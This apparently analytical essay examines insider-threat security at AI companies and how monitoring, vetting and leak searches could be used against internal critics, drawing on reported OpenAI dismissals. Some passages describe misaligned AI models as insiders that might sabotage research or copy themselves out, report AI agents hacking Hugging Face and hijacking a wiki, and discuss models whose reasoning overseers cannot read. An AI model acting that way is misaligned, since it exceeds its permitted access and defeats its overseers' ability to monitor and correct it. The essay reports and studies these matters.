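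The indicator is probably least useful against the attackers that SL5 is meant to stop. RAND's scale places disgruntled employees at SL3. An agent planted by a foreign state has good reason to be cheerful, get on with colleagues and avoid the attention of human resources. Plausibly, states also recruit existing employees, and those who feel badly treated may be easier to recruit. That gives managers a reason to find out why people are unhappy, and perhaps to warn them about approaches from foreign governments, but it is a much weaker reason to read their messages.

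Complaints can also be about security itself. *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*, an Indian Express article published after the bugging case, cites five people familiar with OpenAI's practices. They said that since before ChatGPT launched in late 2022, employees had told top leaders and the board that foreign governments could obtain sensitive information about the company's technology with relative ease. Some employees came to think that management cared more about keeping pace with competitors than about security. OpenAI responded that it invests heavily in security and that its recent actions show the programme is working.

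In a personnel file, those warnings could look like an ongoing pattern of disgruntled behaviour, but they were also what a security team should want employees to report. The people who raised them may have been right. In August 2026, according to one of the newspaper's sources, the executive in charge of a new security initiative reassigned a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers to security infrastructure.

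NIST warns that using human resources records could raise significant privacy concerns. It advises involving a legal team, in consultation with the agency's senior official for privacy, so that monitoring follows the law and the organization's own rules. A private company might not have a comparable official, and its lawyers represent the company rather than the employee. Even when monitoring is lawful, leaders could still use the records against a critic.

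### Personnel and psychological data

One proposal on an internet forum would extend this kind of collection to personnel data, on the grounds that computer logs reveal little about a person's motives. The data would include business travel, past projects, performance reviews and salary history, including a lack of raises or promotions. Software could then monitor some activities more closely than others. For example, it would monitor the file access of a researcher with poor recent reviews more closely, because that researcher is more likely to copy files than to break through a firewall. It could also calculate a trustworthiness score and temporarily withdraw access to sensitive documents when the score fell.

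The proposal, which is one person's suggestion rather than any company's policy, also considers psychological data that a company could collect from questionnaires or employees' social media posts. Its author is wary of this and acknowledges that staff may find questionnaires overbearing and social media collection a violation of privacy. Traits such as narcissism and deceitfulness correlate with deliberate insider threats, but the author considers them impractical for screening because people can hide them. The author also warns that extreme monitoring damages trust and wellbeing, and puts more emphasis on supporting employees who are struggling.

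Still, personnel data would create a particular problem for critics. Someone who argues with executives may get a poor review or miss a promotion because of it. If that lowers the person's trustworthiness score, management's reaction to the dissent is counted as independent evidence that the dissenter is a risk. The security team might never learn about the original argument. This could happen without anyone intending it, with the manager following normal procedures and the software working as designed.

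### Watching AI agents also records their users

Companies also have to guard against their own AI systems. Thiergart and colleagues count misaligned or compromised models, which might sabotage research or copy themselves out of the company, as a distinct form of insider threat. Apollo Research's *Misaligned AI as a new insider risk* similarly argues that organizations increasingly give AI models the kind of authorized access to information, networks and staff that makes a human employee an insider risk.

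This became a practical problem in 2026. In July, OpenAI disclosed that AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, had hacked into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Mint's *AI national security threat* lists the incident with the Ding and Alfozan cases among security worries about the industry.

After an incident like that, investigators want to know which commands an agent ran, which files it opened and what instructions it received. They need the instructions to determine whether the agent exceeded its task or did what someone asked. Judging by how people use agents, the agent's record is also a record of any employee who wrote those instructions, even if no one wants to monitor staff. As employees delegate more work, the record will include more of what they want to know and why.

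For a separate reason, a Just Security article advises companies to log what people ask their internal AI models and what the models answer. In most industries, a log of who opened which file shows who obtained controlled information, but an internal AI model can generate that information on request without anyone opening a file. The article argues that logging these exchanges deters misuse and helps the company detect violations and report them to the government.

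These logs can be useful in a real investigation, and prosecutors have already cited questions Alfozan asked OpenAI's internal tools. But Just Security also expects that most employees will never need to access or generate controlled information. If so, export control is a reason to log the conversations of people who work with such information, but a weak reason to keep everyone's.

### Who should do the vetting

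According to the March draft, companies may need the government's help because private vetting is limited. *About the SL5 Task Force and this standard* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) lists an update dated June 4, 2026. In that version, the SL5 Task Force's *Personnel Screening* control sets out two ways to vet people who can enter a weight enclave without an escort. The copy cited here is hosted outside the task force's own website, so the official wording may differ.

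Under a formal government partnership, agencies would use their existing powers to investigate people and decide whether to clear them. The SL5 Task Force believes this would provide the strongest assurance, but it requires the government's participation and might depend on new laws. The alternative is the SenL framework, which a company can run by itself, although information from the government would help a great deal. The task force's *Open Questions*, in the same version, still lists whether private vetting can be good enough for SL5 as unresolved.

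The main argument for government vetting is that the government has more information. An intelligence agency may know that a candidate's business partner works for a foreign intelligence service, while a company is unlikely to find out. Some companies are trying to close this gap by hiring people with intelligence experience. OpenAI, for example, has reportedly recruited from the CIA (Constantin, 2026, *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*). Former intelligence officers can bring their methods to a company, but not their agency's files or legal powers.

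Government vetting would also take clearance decisions away from executives. Under the SenL framework, a critic's employer collects the file and interprets it. A chief executive who wanted to remove the critic could pressure the security officer who conducts the next rescreening. That would be harder if an outside agency made the decision.

The protection would be limited, however. The government would take over the investigation and the clearance decision, but the company would still run the insider threat programme, with its logs, its personnel records and its power to suspend access. Government investigators would probably interview the employee's managers, so an executive could still influence the outcome. The company can also dismiss an employee who has passed every check.

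Government vetting would also give the state a say over who may work on the most capable models. Whether that is safer depends on who is likely to commit an abuse. An outside agency is a useful check on a chief executive who acts alone. But if the abuse involved the head of government, or the government and the company's leaders working together, the agency could remove the employees who might expose it. Neither company nor government vetting protects against both dangers unless someone independent can review the decisions.

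The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) directs defence, energy and intelligence officials to develop partnerships with "willing" companies within 120 days, a deadline that passed in early October. The government's help may include sharing threat intelligence and "assisting with personnel vetting". The law firm Crowell & Moring notes in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* that the effort is voluntary.

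The memorandum does not define vetting assistance, which could mean anything from checking a name against a list to a full investigation. It also leaves the decision to the company, which could use any intelligence it received about an employee as it liked, subject to any conditions the agencies attached. Like many presidential orders, the memorandum creates no rights enforceable against the government, so an employee who lost a job because of bad information could not rely on it in court.

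Just Security suggests that the government could keep sensitive counterintelligence information and send the company only a recommendation about access. This is partly a response to the California law that lets people request a copy of an investigative report about them. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told a Senate committee that a counterintelligence assessment should not go to the candidate. Just Security adds that Congress could override the relevant state procedures for a defined set of sensitive AI jobs.

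A recommendation alone would give executives less material to misuse than a full file would. But the employee could not correct a mistake in a file that neither they nor the company could read. If the employee had been arguing with the company's leaders, nobody outside the government could tell whether the recommendation was based on a foreign contact or a manager's hostile remark. The copy that California law requires may be inconvenient for investigators, but it is one of the few ways people can find out what others have said about them.

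### The dispute over Anthropic's foreign staff

In June 2026 the US government showed that it could quickly decide who may use a model. On June 12 the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before it could make its newest models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, available to any foreign person, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it suspended access worldwide. It also cut off its foreign employees.

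The letter cited two legal grounds, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, a law firm's analysis. The first is a 2018 law that lets the department set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second is a rule that lets it require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk of an item reaching military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. The analysis calls it novel to treat a model as a controlled item and to claim that giving someone access to it is an export. But companies in other sectors, such as aerospace and chip manufacturing, have limited what foreign staff may see for decades under the "deemed export" rule. Under that rule, a company that shows controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States has exported it to that person's country.

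According to press reports that the law firm cites, this began after another American company told officials that researchers could bypass the models' safeguards and get help with hacking. It did not begin with suspicion of an employee. The Information, a technology news site, reported that administration officials had earlier discussed barring foreign employees of American AI companies from the most capable models, and that the industry's objections kept the idea out of an executive order that month. Just Security recounts both episodes.

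On June 26 a second letter exempted Anthropic's foreign employees, certain trusted partners and those partners' foreign staff from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, but did not mention Fable 5. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on June 30, according to Just Security, and access to Fable returned the next day. Mythos was still limited to approved American institutions when The National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* appeared in July. That article also notes that the department never published the order in the Federal Register, the government's official journal.

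The June 12 letter was an export control, not a vetting decision. It restricted employees by nationality, so nobody needed to investigate them, and for two weeks they could not use Mythos 5, whatever their record or job. A formal government partnership might handle access far more carefully. Still, a foreign employee who has seen this happen has a reason to avoid trouble with both the government and the company, and might hesitate to disclose something that would embarrass them.

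Nationality is also a crude guide to risk. After the bugging case, Amy Kremer, who chairs the advocacy group Humans First, warned that foreign nationals at AI companies could expose sensitive information. Alfozan is a Saudi citizen, but Mint reports that he is also a lawful permanent resident of the United States. American export rules do not ordinarily treat permanent residents as foreign persons, so a restriction like the one in the June letter would probably not have applied to him. DiMolfetta and Croxton (2026), in *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI’s insider threat problem*, report that researchers instead called for tighter controls on employees' access to sensitive information. A company can apply those controls to everyone, regardless of nationality.

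A broad restriction on foreign staff would hurt the industry. Just Security cites an estimate that in July 2023 roughly 70 percent of leading AI researchers in the United States were born or educated abroad, though many are probably citizens or permanent residents by now. A company can apply for a licence for an individual employee, but must keep that person away from the controlled work while the application is pending. Chinese nationals, who include many of the field's best researchers, can't use the exceptions for some partner countries.

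Just Security favors judging each person by their contacts and conduct rather than excluding people by nationality. The review would consider regular travel to certain countries, continuing contact with their citizens or agents, and business or financial ties there. This approach is fairer and more likely to find an actual spy, but it requires someone to collect and keep more revealing information about every foreign employee in a sensitive job than a nationality rule would.

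## How leaders could turn these tools on internal critics

If a company keeps access logs, divides its research into compartments, holds a vetting file on each employee and runs an insider threat programme, a leader could use these measures to try to silence critics. The records could help the leader find out who made a disclosure or predict who is about to make one. The leader could also cut off a critic's access, or search the critic's past for a security violation that would justify dismissal.

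There is no public proof that any AI company has deliberately turned security tools on an internal critic. OpenAI has dismissed several safety researchers over alleged leaks. Some of them believe the real reason was their criticism, but the company denies this.

### Tracing a disclosure to its source

When a journalist publishes internal company information, investigators can start by working out which documents the story draws on and using access logs to list the employees who opened each one. The lists may be long, but few people will be on all of them.

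As an illustration, suppose that a company has 3,000 employees and that a story quotes three documents, which 20 percent, 10 percent and 5 percent of the staff opened. If people who opened one document were no more likely than anyone else to open the others, the number who opened all three would be about

3,000 × 0.20 × 0.10 × 0.05 = 3.

The least-read document alone would leave investigators with 150 suspects. If they looked for people who had opened all three documents, they would have only a handful to question. These would be the three people who opened them all by chance, plus the source if that person had opened them all on purpose.

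In practice, people who read one document about a project tend to read the others. Suppose all the readers work in a research department of 600 people, where everyone opened the first document, half opened the second and a quarter opened the third. The company-wide percentages are the same as before, but now about 600 × 0.5 × 0.25 = 75 people opened all three. If everyone who opened the third document had also opened the other two, the number would be 150. A source is therefore much safer if the documents come from one busy project than if they come from unrelated ones. Compartmentalization makes the source easier to identify, because few people belong to more than one compartment. If each document came from a different compartment, perhaps only one person could have opened all three.

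The method can also point to the wrong person. The source might have seen one document on a colleague's screen without opening it, or the journalist might have had two sources, neither of whom opened all three documents. The people on every list would then be innocent, and they would probably include anyone whose job is to look across projects, such as a safety researcher or an auditor.

Investigators can narrow the list of possible sources by checking messages, calendars and door logs. If the company uses traceable copies and the journalist prints the text, the wording may identify the source immediately.

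Access logs are less useful for identifying the source of a disclosure when many employees can read the same material. Five people familiar with OpenAI's practices told Reuters, in a report carried by NDTV, that the company stored most of its code in a single repository, where anyone with access could see details of sensitive projects unrelated to their own work. OpenAI says it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict controls. Such controls make spying harder, but they also leave fewer suspects after a disclosure.

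### Searching everyone's messages

In February 2026 the technology news site The Information reported that OpenAI was using a special version of ChatGPT to look for leakers. When an article about the company's internal affairs appears, its security team gives the text to this tool, which can read internal documents and employees' Slack messages and email. The tool looks for files and channels that contain the published information and shows who had access to them, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT*.

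The account comes from one unnamed source, and there is no known case of the tool catching anyone. It is also unclear what makes this version of ChatGPT special. The Decoder points out that OpenAI's engineers had recently presented an internal data-analysis agent that draws on Slack messages and Google Docs and could be used for this purpose.

If the account is right, such a tool makes it much cheaper to read what employees write. If each of the 3,000 employees sends 50 messages a day for 250 working days a year, together they send 37.5 million messages a year. At ten seconds a message, one person would need about 104,000 hours to read them, or 52 years of full-time work. If the average message is 50 tokens long, they come to about 1.9 billion tokens. Software could read them all for less than $10,000 at half a cent per thousand tokens, which is slightly above RAND's 2024 estimate of the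 cost of running a model.

When people had to read the messages themselves, a company needed a suspect before it started, and somebody had to choose that suspect and probably give a reason. Cheap software lets the company search everyone's messages first and use the results to identify suspects. A language model can also recognise a fact that someone has reworded, which a keyword search would miss. Because each search costs so little, the company can look into minor disclosures that it would once have ignored.

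These advantages would help a team trying to find out who sold a research idea. But the tool only needs a text to compare with the company's records, so it would work just as well on an article about a safety failure that executives had concealed.

Investigators using the tool still have a lot of work to do, because having access to a fact doesn't prove that someone leaked it, and a popular Slack channel may have hundreds of members. The tool also can't search a conversation in a bar or a message on a personal phone, which gives investigators a reason to ask for the phone too.

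### Predicting who is about to make a disclosure

An insider threat programme looks for unusual behaviour in computer logs, personnel files, travel records and sometimes messages. Someone preparing to report wrongdoing may well stand out, because they may read documents outside their normal work, save copies as evidence and write to people outside the company. They may also have argued with their managers, and the programme may treat disgruntlement as a warning sign.

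Suppose that a company of 5,000 people has 2 spies and 20 potential whistleblowers, meaning employees who are considering a report to a regulator or a journalist. An alert catches 80 percent of both groups and wrongly flags 2 percent of the other 4,978 people. On average, it flags

(0.8 × 2) + (0.8 × 20) + (0.02 × 4,978) = 1.6 + 16 + 99.6 ≈ 117 people.

Of the 117 people, fewer than 2 are spies, 16 are potential whistleblowers and about 100 are neither. Investigators have to look into all of them to find the spies, and they would probably discover what many of the 16 were planning. The company would then know the names of most of its potential whistleblowers, even if nobody had set out to find them.

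Nobody knows how many spies or potential whistleblowers any AI company has, so the figures of 2 spies and 20 potential whistleblowers are guesses. But if the alert catches both groups equally well, it will flag them in proportion to their numbers, so a company with more potential whistleblowers than spies will flag more potential whistleblowers.

The calculation depends on the assumption that the two groups behave alike. For theft of weights, this is mostly false, because a thief has to move a huge file and a whistleblower may need only a few pages. An alert for large transfers might catch 80 percent of spies but only the usual 2 percent of potential whistleblowers. An alert for complaints and outside contacts might catch 80 percent of the whistleblowers but only 20 percent of the spies, because a trained spy avoids drawing attention. The results would be very different:

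| What the alert notices | Spies flagged (of 2) | Potential whistleblowers flagged (of 20) | Other staff flagged (of 4,978) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour common to both groups | 1.6 | 16 | about 100 |
| Large transfers of data | 1.6 | 0.4 | about 100 |
| Complaints and outside contacts | 0.4 | 16 | about 100 |

Spies who want information are harder to tell apart from whistleblowers than spies who want weights. Alfozan, for example, allegedly asked a staff AI tool about meetings with Saudi officials. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, said on the Dwarkesh Podcast in June 2024 that he had questioned the company's leaders about building AI infrastructure with authoritarian governments. Someone with that concern could have asked the tool much the same questions.

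Spies and whistleblowers still differ in some ways. A spy may have unexplained money, a hidden second employer or regular contact with a foreign official. A whistleblower will often have complained to managers first, which a spy has little reason to do. An open complaint should therefore make investigators somewhat less suspicious of espionage, but a programme that looks for disgruntlement makes them more suspicious.

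Security specialists don't always want to distinguish employees who leak to the press from spies. A government agency may consider it harmful for an employee to give classified files to a newspaper, whatever the motive. A June 2026 memorandum by Apollo Research on AI models as insiders lists whistleblowing, in which a model covertly reports information, among the harms such models could cause. Its examples of human insiders include Edward Snowden and Chelsea Manning alongside Robert Hanssen, an FBI official who gave secrets to a foreign state. A company that copied this approach could treat a report to a journalist as a security incident even if nobody had decided to suppress criticism.

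False alarms also accumulate. If the alert ran every month and its mistakes fell on people at random each time, it would flag about 22 percent of the innocent staff, or more than 1,000 people, at least once in a year. In practice, it would probably flag some of the same people repeatedly, such as those who work odd hours or on several projects. A single old alert is poor evidence, but it could look bad in a file meant to justify a dismissal.

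### Cutting off a critic's access

Isolating a critic requires the least information. The company needs a list of the systems, projects and rooms the person can access, and someone with the authority to restrict that access. A security officer could remove the critic from a compartment, lower the sensitivity level they are cleared for, or suspend their account during a review.

Leaders can take any of these steps without accusing the critic of anything. Need-to-know rules already keep most secrets from most people, so leaders can give the official reason that the critic's work no longer requires the access. The critic then has no finding to challenge. Colleagues who follow the rules will also stop discussing the project with the critic. After a few months, leaders can truthfully reply to objections by saying that the critic doesn't know the current facts.

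A leader could shut out potential critics before anyone objects. If safety researchers are never admitted to the compartment for a questionable project, no one has to revoke their access, and they may not know the project exists. This would be very hard to detect from outside, because a company sincerely protecting a valuable idea might leave them out too.

Secrecy can also separate employees from outside experts who might support their concerns. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI allowed METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to conduct a limited inquiry. *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, Hindustan Times' reprint of a Wall Street Journal article, describes a disagreement over how much METR should see. Mia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep outside groups from viewing the company's intellectual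 property. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher whom OpenAI had assigned to work with METR, warned colleagues that METR would not get enough access.

Both had a point, because someone who steals a new model design can use it to build a competing model, but an expert who cannot see the design can say little about whether people will be able to supervise the model. Anthropic later agreed to give METR's staff access much like an employee's, but it told its employees not to share certain categories of information with them, including model architectures, because it considered these likely to leak.

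### Searching for grounds to dismiss

A leader who wants to remove a critic altogether can search old records for a violation. This works best with records that cover years of ordinary work, such as messages, shared documents and logs of opened files. In the example above, each employee sent 12,500 messages a year. If one message in a thousand arguably broke a rule about confidential information, the average employee would have sent about a dozen such messages a year. The leader could carefully search only the critic's messages and find an arguable violation without inventing one.

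If leaders use a security violation as a pretext for firing a critic, the pretext is hard to expose because the violation may be real. The employee would have to show that other people did the same thing and kept their jobs, and the company holds the records that could prove it.

### The dismissal of Leopold Aschenbrenner

Aschenbrenner joined OpenAI in 2023 to work on its superalignment team, which sought ways to control AI systems far more capable than people. That year he wrote an internal memo titled "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab", NDTV reports. He considered the company's security "egregiously insufficient" to stop foreign spies from stealing model weights or key research ideas. He told the Dwarkesh Podcast that he first showed the memo to a few colleagues and a couple of leaders, most of whom called it helpful. After a major security incident, he also sent it to a couple of board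 members.

A hacker breached OpenAI's internal messaging systems and copied details of its technology from an online forum for employees, according to The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), a reprint from The New York Times. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds its models. Executives told staff in April 2023 but did not inform the public or the FBI. They believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government.

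Aschenbrenner says that leaders were very unhappy that he had gone to the board and that human resources gave him a formal warning. He says someone there told him it was racist to worry about espionage by the Chinese Communist Party. In November 2023 the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and most employees signed a letter calling for his return. Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board* notes that Aschenbrenner was one of the few who did not sign.

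OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner in April 2024. He says this followed a conversation with a lawyer that quickly turned adversarial. The lawyer asked about his views on AI progress and security, whether the government should be involved, whether he and his team were loyal to the company, and what he had done during the attempt to remove Altman. Company representatives then talked to some of his colleagues and told him he was fired. He says they had gone through "all of my digital artifacts" from his time at OpenAI and found the leak that way.

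The alleged leak was a brainstorming document about the safety and security measures the company would need in future. Aschenbrenner had shared it with three outside researchers for feedback more than six months earlier. He says that OpenAI's staff often shared safety ideas this way, that he had removed a reference to a future computing cluster, and that he sent the document from his work account without trying to hide it. When he asked which part was confidential, the company cited a line about planning for artificial general intelligence, or human-level AI, by 2027 or 2028. He didn't consider this confidential, because OpenAI had publicly given the superalignment team a four-year horizon.

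He says OpenAI also told him he had been unforthcoming, because he didn't at first remember who had received the document. By his account, the company also objected to his telling outside researchers that the government would eventually take over the development of such systems. On this point it cited a private message he had sent to a friendly colleague five or six months earlier.

Aschenbrenner says OpenAI explicitly told him that it was firing him rather than warning him because it had already warned him over the security memo. OpenAI spokesperson Liz Bourgeois replied that the company appreciated his concerns and that they "did not lead to his separation". OpenAI also disagreed with many of his later claims about its security and the circumstances of his departure, according to Goldman (2025), *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy into*.

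OpenAI's and Aschenbrenner's accounts of his dismissal may conflict less than they seem to. OpenAI might regard the shared document as the cause and the earlier warning as part of his disciplinary record. Aschenbrenner saw the warning itself as punishment for going to the board, so a later second offence would make little difference to him.

The main dispute is whether the document mattered. Without seeing it or the investigators' findings, outsiders can't judge whether it contained anything confidential or whether OpenAI ignored similar sharing by other people. Woo and Palazzolo, who reported the dismissal for The Information, wrote that the company had also fired Pavel Izmailov, a researcher who worked on reasoning, for alleged leaking, which could mean that OpenAI was enforcing its rules more generally. But Izmailov had also spent time on the safety team, and it was unclear what either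 man was accused of leaking.

Colleagues also disagree about Aschenbrenner. Goldman quotes an OpenAI researcher who found his willingness to annoy senior people alarming. Two people told her they had overheard him at a holiday party telling Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, how many AI chips OpenAI had. Aschenbrenner and Wang deny it, and the alleged remark had nothing to do with his dismissal. But an employee can be right about a company's security and still be careless with its secrets.

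If Aschenbrenner is right about the search, the order of events is still troubling. Investigators questioned him about his loyalty and opinions, searched everything he had written at work, and then found a months-old violation. He doesn't say what prompted the investigation. They may have had a good reason for it, such as a tip about a leak, and his views on the government's role could have been relevant if they believed he was sharing company plans.

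OpenAI could apparently do all this in 2024, when its own critics thought its security was poor. Aschenbrenner wanted much more monitoring. In Situational Awareness, the essay series he published two months after his dismissal, he proposed that companies "vet, silo, and intensively monitor" the few dozen people who need to know the details of an important breakthrough. Such a programme might have stopped some of the espionage he feared, but it would also have given OpenAI more records of his own conduct to search.

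### Three more dismissals in 2026

On October 1, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, for mishandling sensitive information. All three had been outspoken in public. In September, Balesni had posted that he thought AI was more than 10 percent likely to kill all humans. Korbak had written that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did, but happy that he could say so, as The Standard's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info* reports.

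The researchers had been arguing inside the company about a technical risk. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, which gives people a way to check what a model is planning. The researchers worried that models with new designs would do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Balesni and some colleagues proposed that AI companies agree not to build models whose reasoning people can't read.

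On September 1, The Information reported that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called the reporting confused. Within weeks, the company opened a leak investigation, which Hindustan Times describes in detail. Security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones. Balesni says investigators named Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher outside the company, as the suspected leaker and asked to see chats with him on the encrypted app Signal. Some had set those messages to disappear. A week later, OpenAI called all three into separate meetings at the same time and fired them.

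Balesni and Korbak say leaders gave the disappearing messages as one reason for the dismissals. An OpenAI spokeswoman said the company had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason. Greenblatt denies leaking anything confidential to The Information, and the three researchers deny ever sharing OpenAI's confidential information with outsiders. Nobody has said publicly whether the investigators used the special version of ChatGPT.

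Wang says OpenAI told her she was fired for repeatedly accessing an executive's email. By her account, she had asked the company to remove this access nearly a year earlier, then opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately. The spokeswoman said OpenAI had no problem with the access itself, which leaves it unclear what Wang did wrong. Her case also suggests that employees benefit from tight access controls, since someone with access they don't need can easily create a log entry that looks like a violation.

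Korbak's dispute with OpenAI is about conversations that were part of his job. He was the company's main technical contact with METR, and he says his managers told him verbally that they were firing him for how he communicated with METR. They gave no details and put nothing in writing, according to his post in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* reports that the three researchers wrote that they had communicated with outside parties in coordination with board members and senior executives.

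OpenAI replied on October 9 that it had not dismissed the three researchers for raising safety concerns. It said the investigation had uncovered a "significant breach of trust" beyond what they described in their letter. In the full statement, which appears in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, OpenAI does not explain what the breach was.

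Some evidence supports OpenAI's side. It began the investigation after an article about one of its most valuable secrets appeared, so it had an obvious reason to look for a leak. It had also tolerated weeks of public criticism from these researchers. Such criticism was common in the industry by then. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, the blogger thezvi quotes a post in which Wang said she was one of 1,386 people who had signed a petition asking the US government to pace AI development. Criticism alone does not explain why the company chose these three, although they were unusually close to both the METR inquiry and the argument about new designs.

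The disappearing messages are weak evidence for either side. A leaker would have good reason to use them, but Korbak calls them a "basic security best practice" throughout Silicon Valley. Employees are also more likely to move sensitive conversations off Slack if they expect their company to search it. If the company then treats private channels as suspicious, part of its evidence will be a result of its own monitoring.

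The dismissals could discourage criticism even if they were justified. Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to talk to outside groups or raise safety concerns. He is not a neutral witness, but the fear is plausible because those colleagues don't know what the three did wrong either. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that twenty House Democrats asked Altman at the end of October to protect whistleblowers at OpenAI. The company says it generally keeps employment matters private. This can spare former employees some public accusations, but it leaves the remaining staff to guess which conversations could get them fired.

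## How much a security programme adds to an employer's power

OpenAI searched Leopold Aschenbrenner's work and dismissed him in 2024. By his account, the company's security at the time was far too weak to stop a foreign state. A much stronger security programme might therefore add little to what a company's leaders can already do to a critic.

### What employers can already do

In the United States, employers can generally read what staff write on company email and chat, especially after warning them. Most can also dismiss people without giving a reason. OpenAI's recent advertisement for a *Security Engineer, Insider Threat Detection & Response* describes the job as "at-will", meaning either side can end it at any time. Laws against retaliation limit this power, but an employee who relies on them has to show why the company acted.

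Companies also collect many of the relevant records before they reach SL3. RAND's SL1 includes a log of who accessed the weights. At SL2, a company records every sensitive interaction in a system that lets people add entries but not edit them. It also has security cameras and badge readers, and installs monitoring software on devices before they can join the internal network. So a company that only wanted to stop opportunistic hackers would already have a lot of information about its staff.

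OpenAI had started on the higher levels by early 2024. In another job advertisement, *Insider Risk Investigator*, the company sought someone with experience of software that analyses users' behaviour. The investigator would find threats by "correlating data from various sources" and work with the legal and human resources departments. MSPoweruser's *OpenAI now hires investigators to crack down on leakers from inside* dated the vacancy to January 2024 or earlier and interpreted it as a move against leaks, although the advertisement doesn't mention the press.

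This is good evidence that the power to investigate staff doesn't depend on reaching SL5, but weaker evidence that security programmes add little to an employer's power. OpenAI described the job as part of its "commitment to the White House", probably meaning the voluntary commitments of July 2023, in which leading AI companies promised to invest in safeguards against insider threats. The company was therefore hiring an investigator partly because of concern about model theft. Treating the investigator as an ordinary employer power would understate how much that concern has already added to the company's power.

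### What SL3 and higher levels add

This table lists the main additions. The left-hand column combines RAND's lower levels with what large employers commonly do, and the last row is an inference.

| | Ordinary employer, SL1 or SL2 | Added at SL3 or above |
|---|---|---|
| Records | Messages, access logs and personnel files, usually held by separate offices | One team combines them and looks for unusual behaviour |
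| Background | CV, references, perhaps a criminal records check | Checks on all staff, with repeated screening of people who have sensitive access; at SL5, a long personal disclosure |
| Rooms | Cameras and badge readers | At SL5, rooms where nobody works alone or carries a phone |
| Security staff | Possibly one person at SL1; a team on call at SL2 | At least 24 people, or 5 percent of all staff if that is more |
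| Reason for secrecy | Trade secrets and employees' privacy | Details could also help a foreign spy |

Combining the records saves an investigator time, but a determined executive could order the same search at an ordinary company. Continuous monitoring is the more important change. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes a dedicated team that continuously supervises who can access the company's model infrastructure and how each person uses that access, in order to find anomalies and access that people no longer need. OpenAI's newer advertisement asks for an engineer who can automate investigations from beginning to end and supply evidence to human resources and legal staff. A leader who wanted to know about a critic might not have to order a search, because the team could already have an alert about that person.

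RAND's staffing figure of 5 percent suggests that a company of 5,000 people would have 250 security staff. Most would protect networks and buildings, but if one in ten worked on insider cases, the company would have 25 full-time investigators. Espionage is rare, so they would probably also have time to pursue small leaks.

Vetting can reveal a debt, a psychiatric diagnosis or a relative abroad, which an employer might never learn about even by reading all of an employee's work email. At SL3, RAND recommends extensive screening every six months for everyone with access to the weights or other sensitive systems, more than twice as often as the SL5 Standard requires for custodians. Each screening also gives the employer an opportunity to withdraw the employee's access. Managers can already dismiss critics, but vetting also lets a security officer find a critic unreliable. If several companies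 used the same sensitivity levels and exchanged results, the critic's next employer could see that finding.

The effect of citing security as a reason for secrecy is harder to estimate. A company that refuses to explain a critic's dismissal because the details would reveal how it catches spies may be telling the truth. The critic can still sue, and courts have procedures for confidential evidence, but colleagues and journalists will not see that evidence. Citing security can also persuade people inside the company to cooperate. A human resources manager who would refuse to hand over a personnel file because the chief executive was annoyed might hand it over if the security team asked.

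### What a critic can still say

None of this prevents an employee from meeting a journalist after work and describing what they remember. In September 2026, Reuters reported that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German wiki site earlier in the year. The story included comments from unnamed OpenAI employees who had known about the incident for weeks, and OpenAI confirmed the incident only afterwards (Nolan 2026, in Fortune). By then the company had reportedly been using its leak-search tool for at least seven months.

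Five people talked to Reuters for an investigation it published in November, a month after OpenAI confirmed the dismissal of three safety researchers. This suggests that employees weren't too frightened to talk, but some of the five may have left the company, which would make talking less risky. Nobody can count the people who decided to say nothing.

Software on a company's own systems can't record private conversations, so the company has to rely on rules that require employees to report what they do outside work. Thiergart and colleagues propose such rules in their section on access agreements. At SenL-1 and SenL-2, staff sign an ordinary non-disclosure agreement and acknowledge that the company monitors them. From SenL-3, they must also report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs. From SenL-4, they must also notify the company of travel, and SenL-5 adds restrictions that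 continue after they leave.

A duty to report foreign contacts would not normally cover an American journalist or regulator, but it might cover a British reporter or a European Union official, depending on how the company defines a foreign contact. If a critic met one of them, reporting the meeting would alert the company. Not reporting it would break a rule and give the company grounds for dismissal, regardless of what the critic had said.

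Personal phones are a partial exception. The SL5 Standard bars them from secure rooms but does not let the company see what is on them. OpenAI nevertheless asked the three researchers to unlock their phones in 2026, and an employee who fears for their job may find it hard to refuse. OpenAI has also advertised for an Open Source Insider Risk Investigator, who would search public sources. This could uncover a critic's social media posts, but not a private call.

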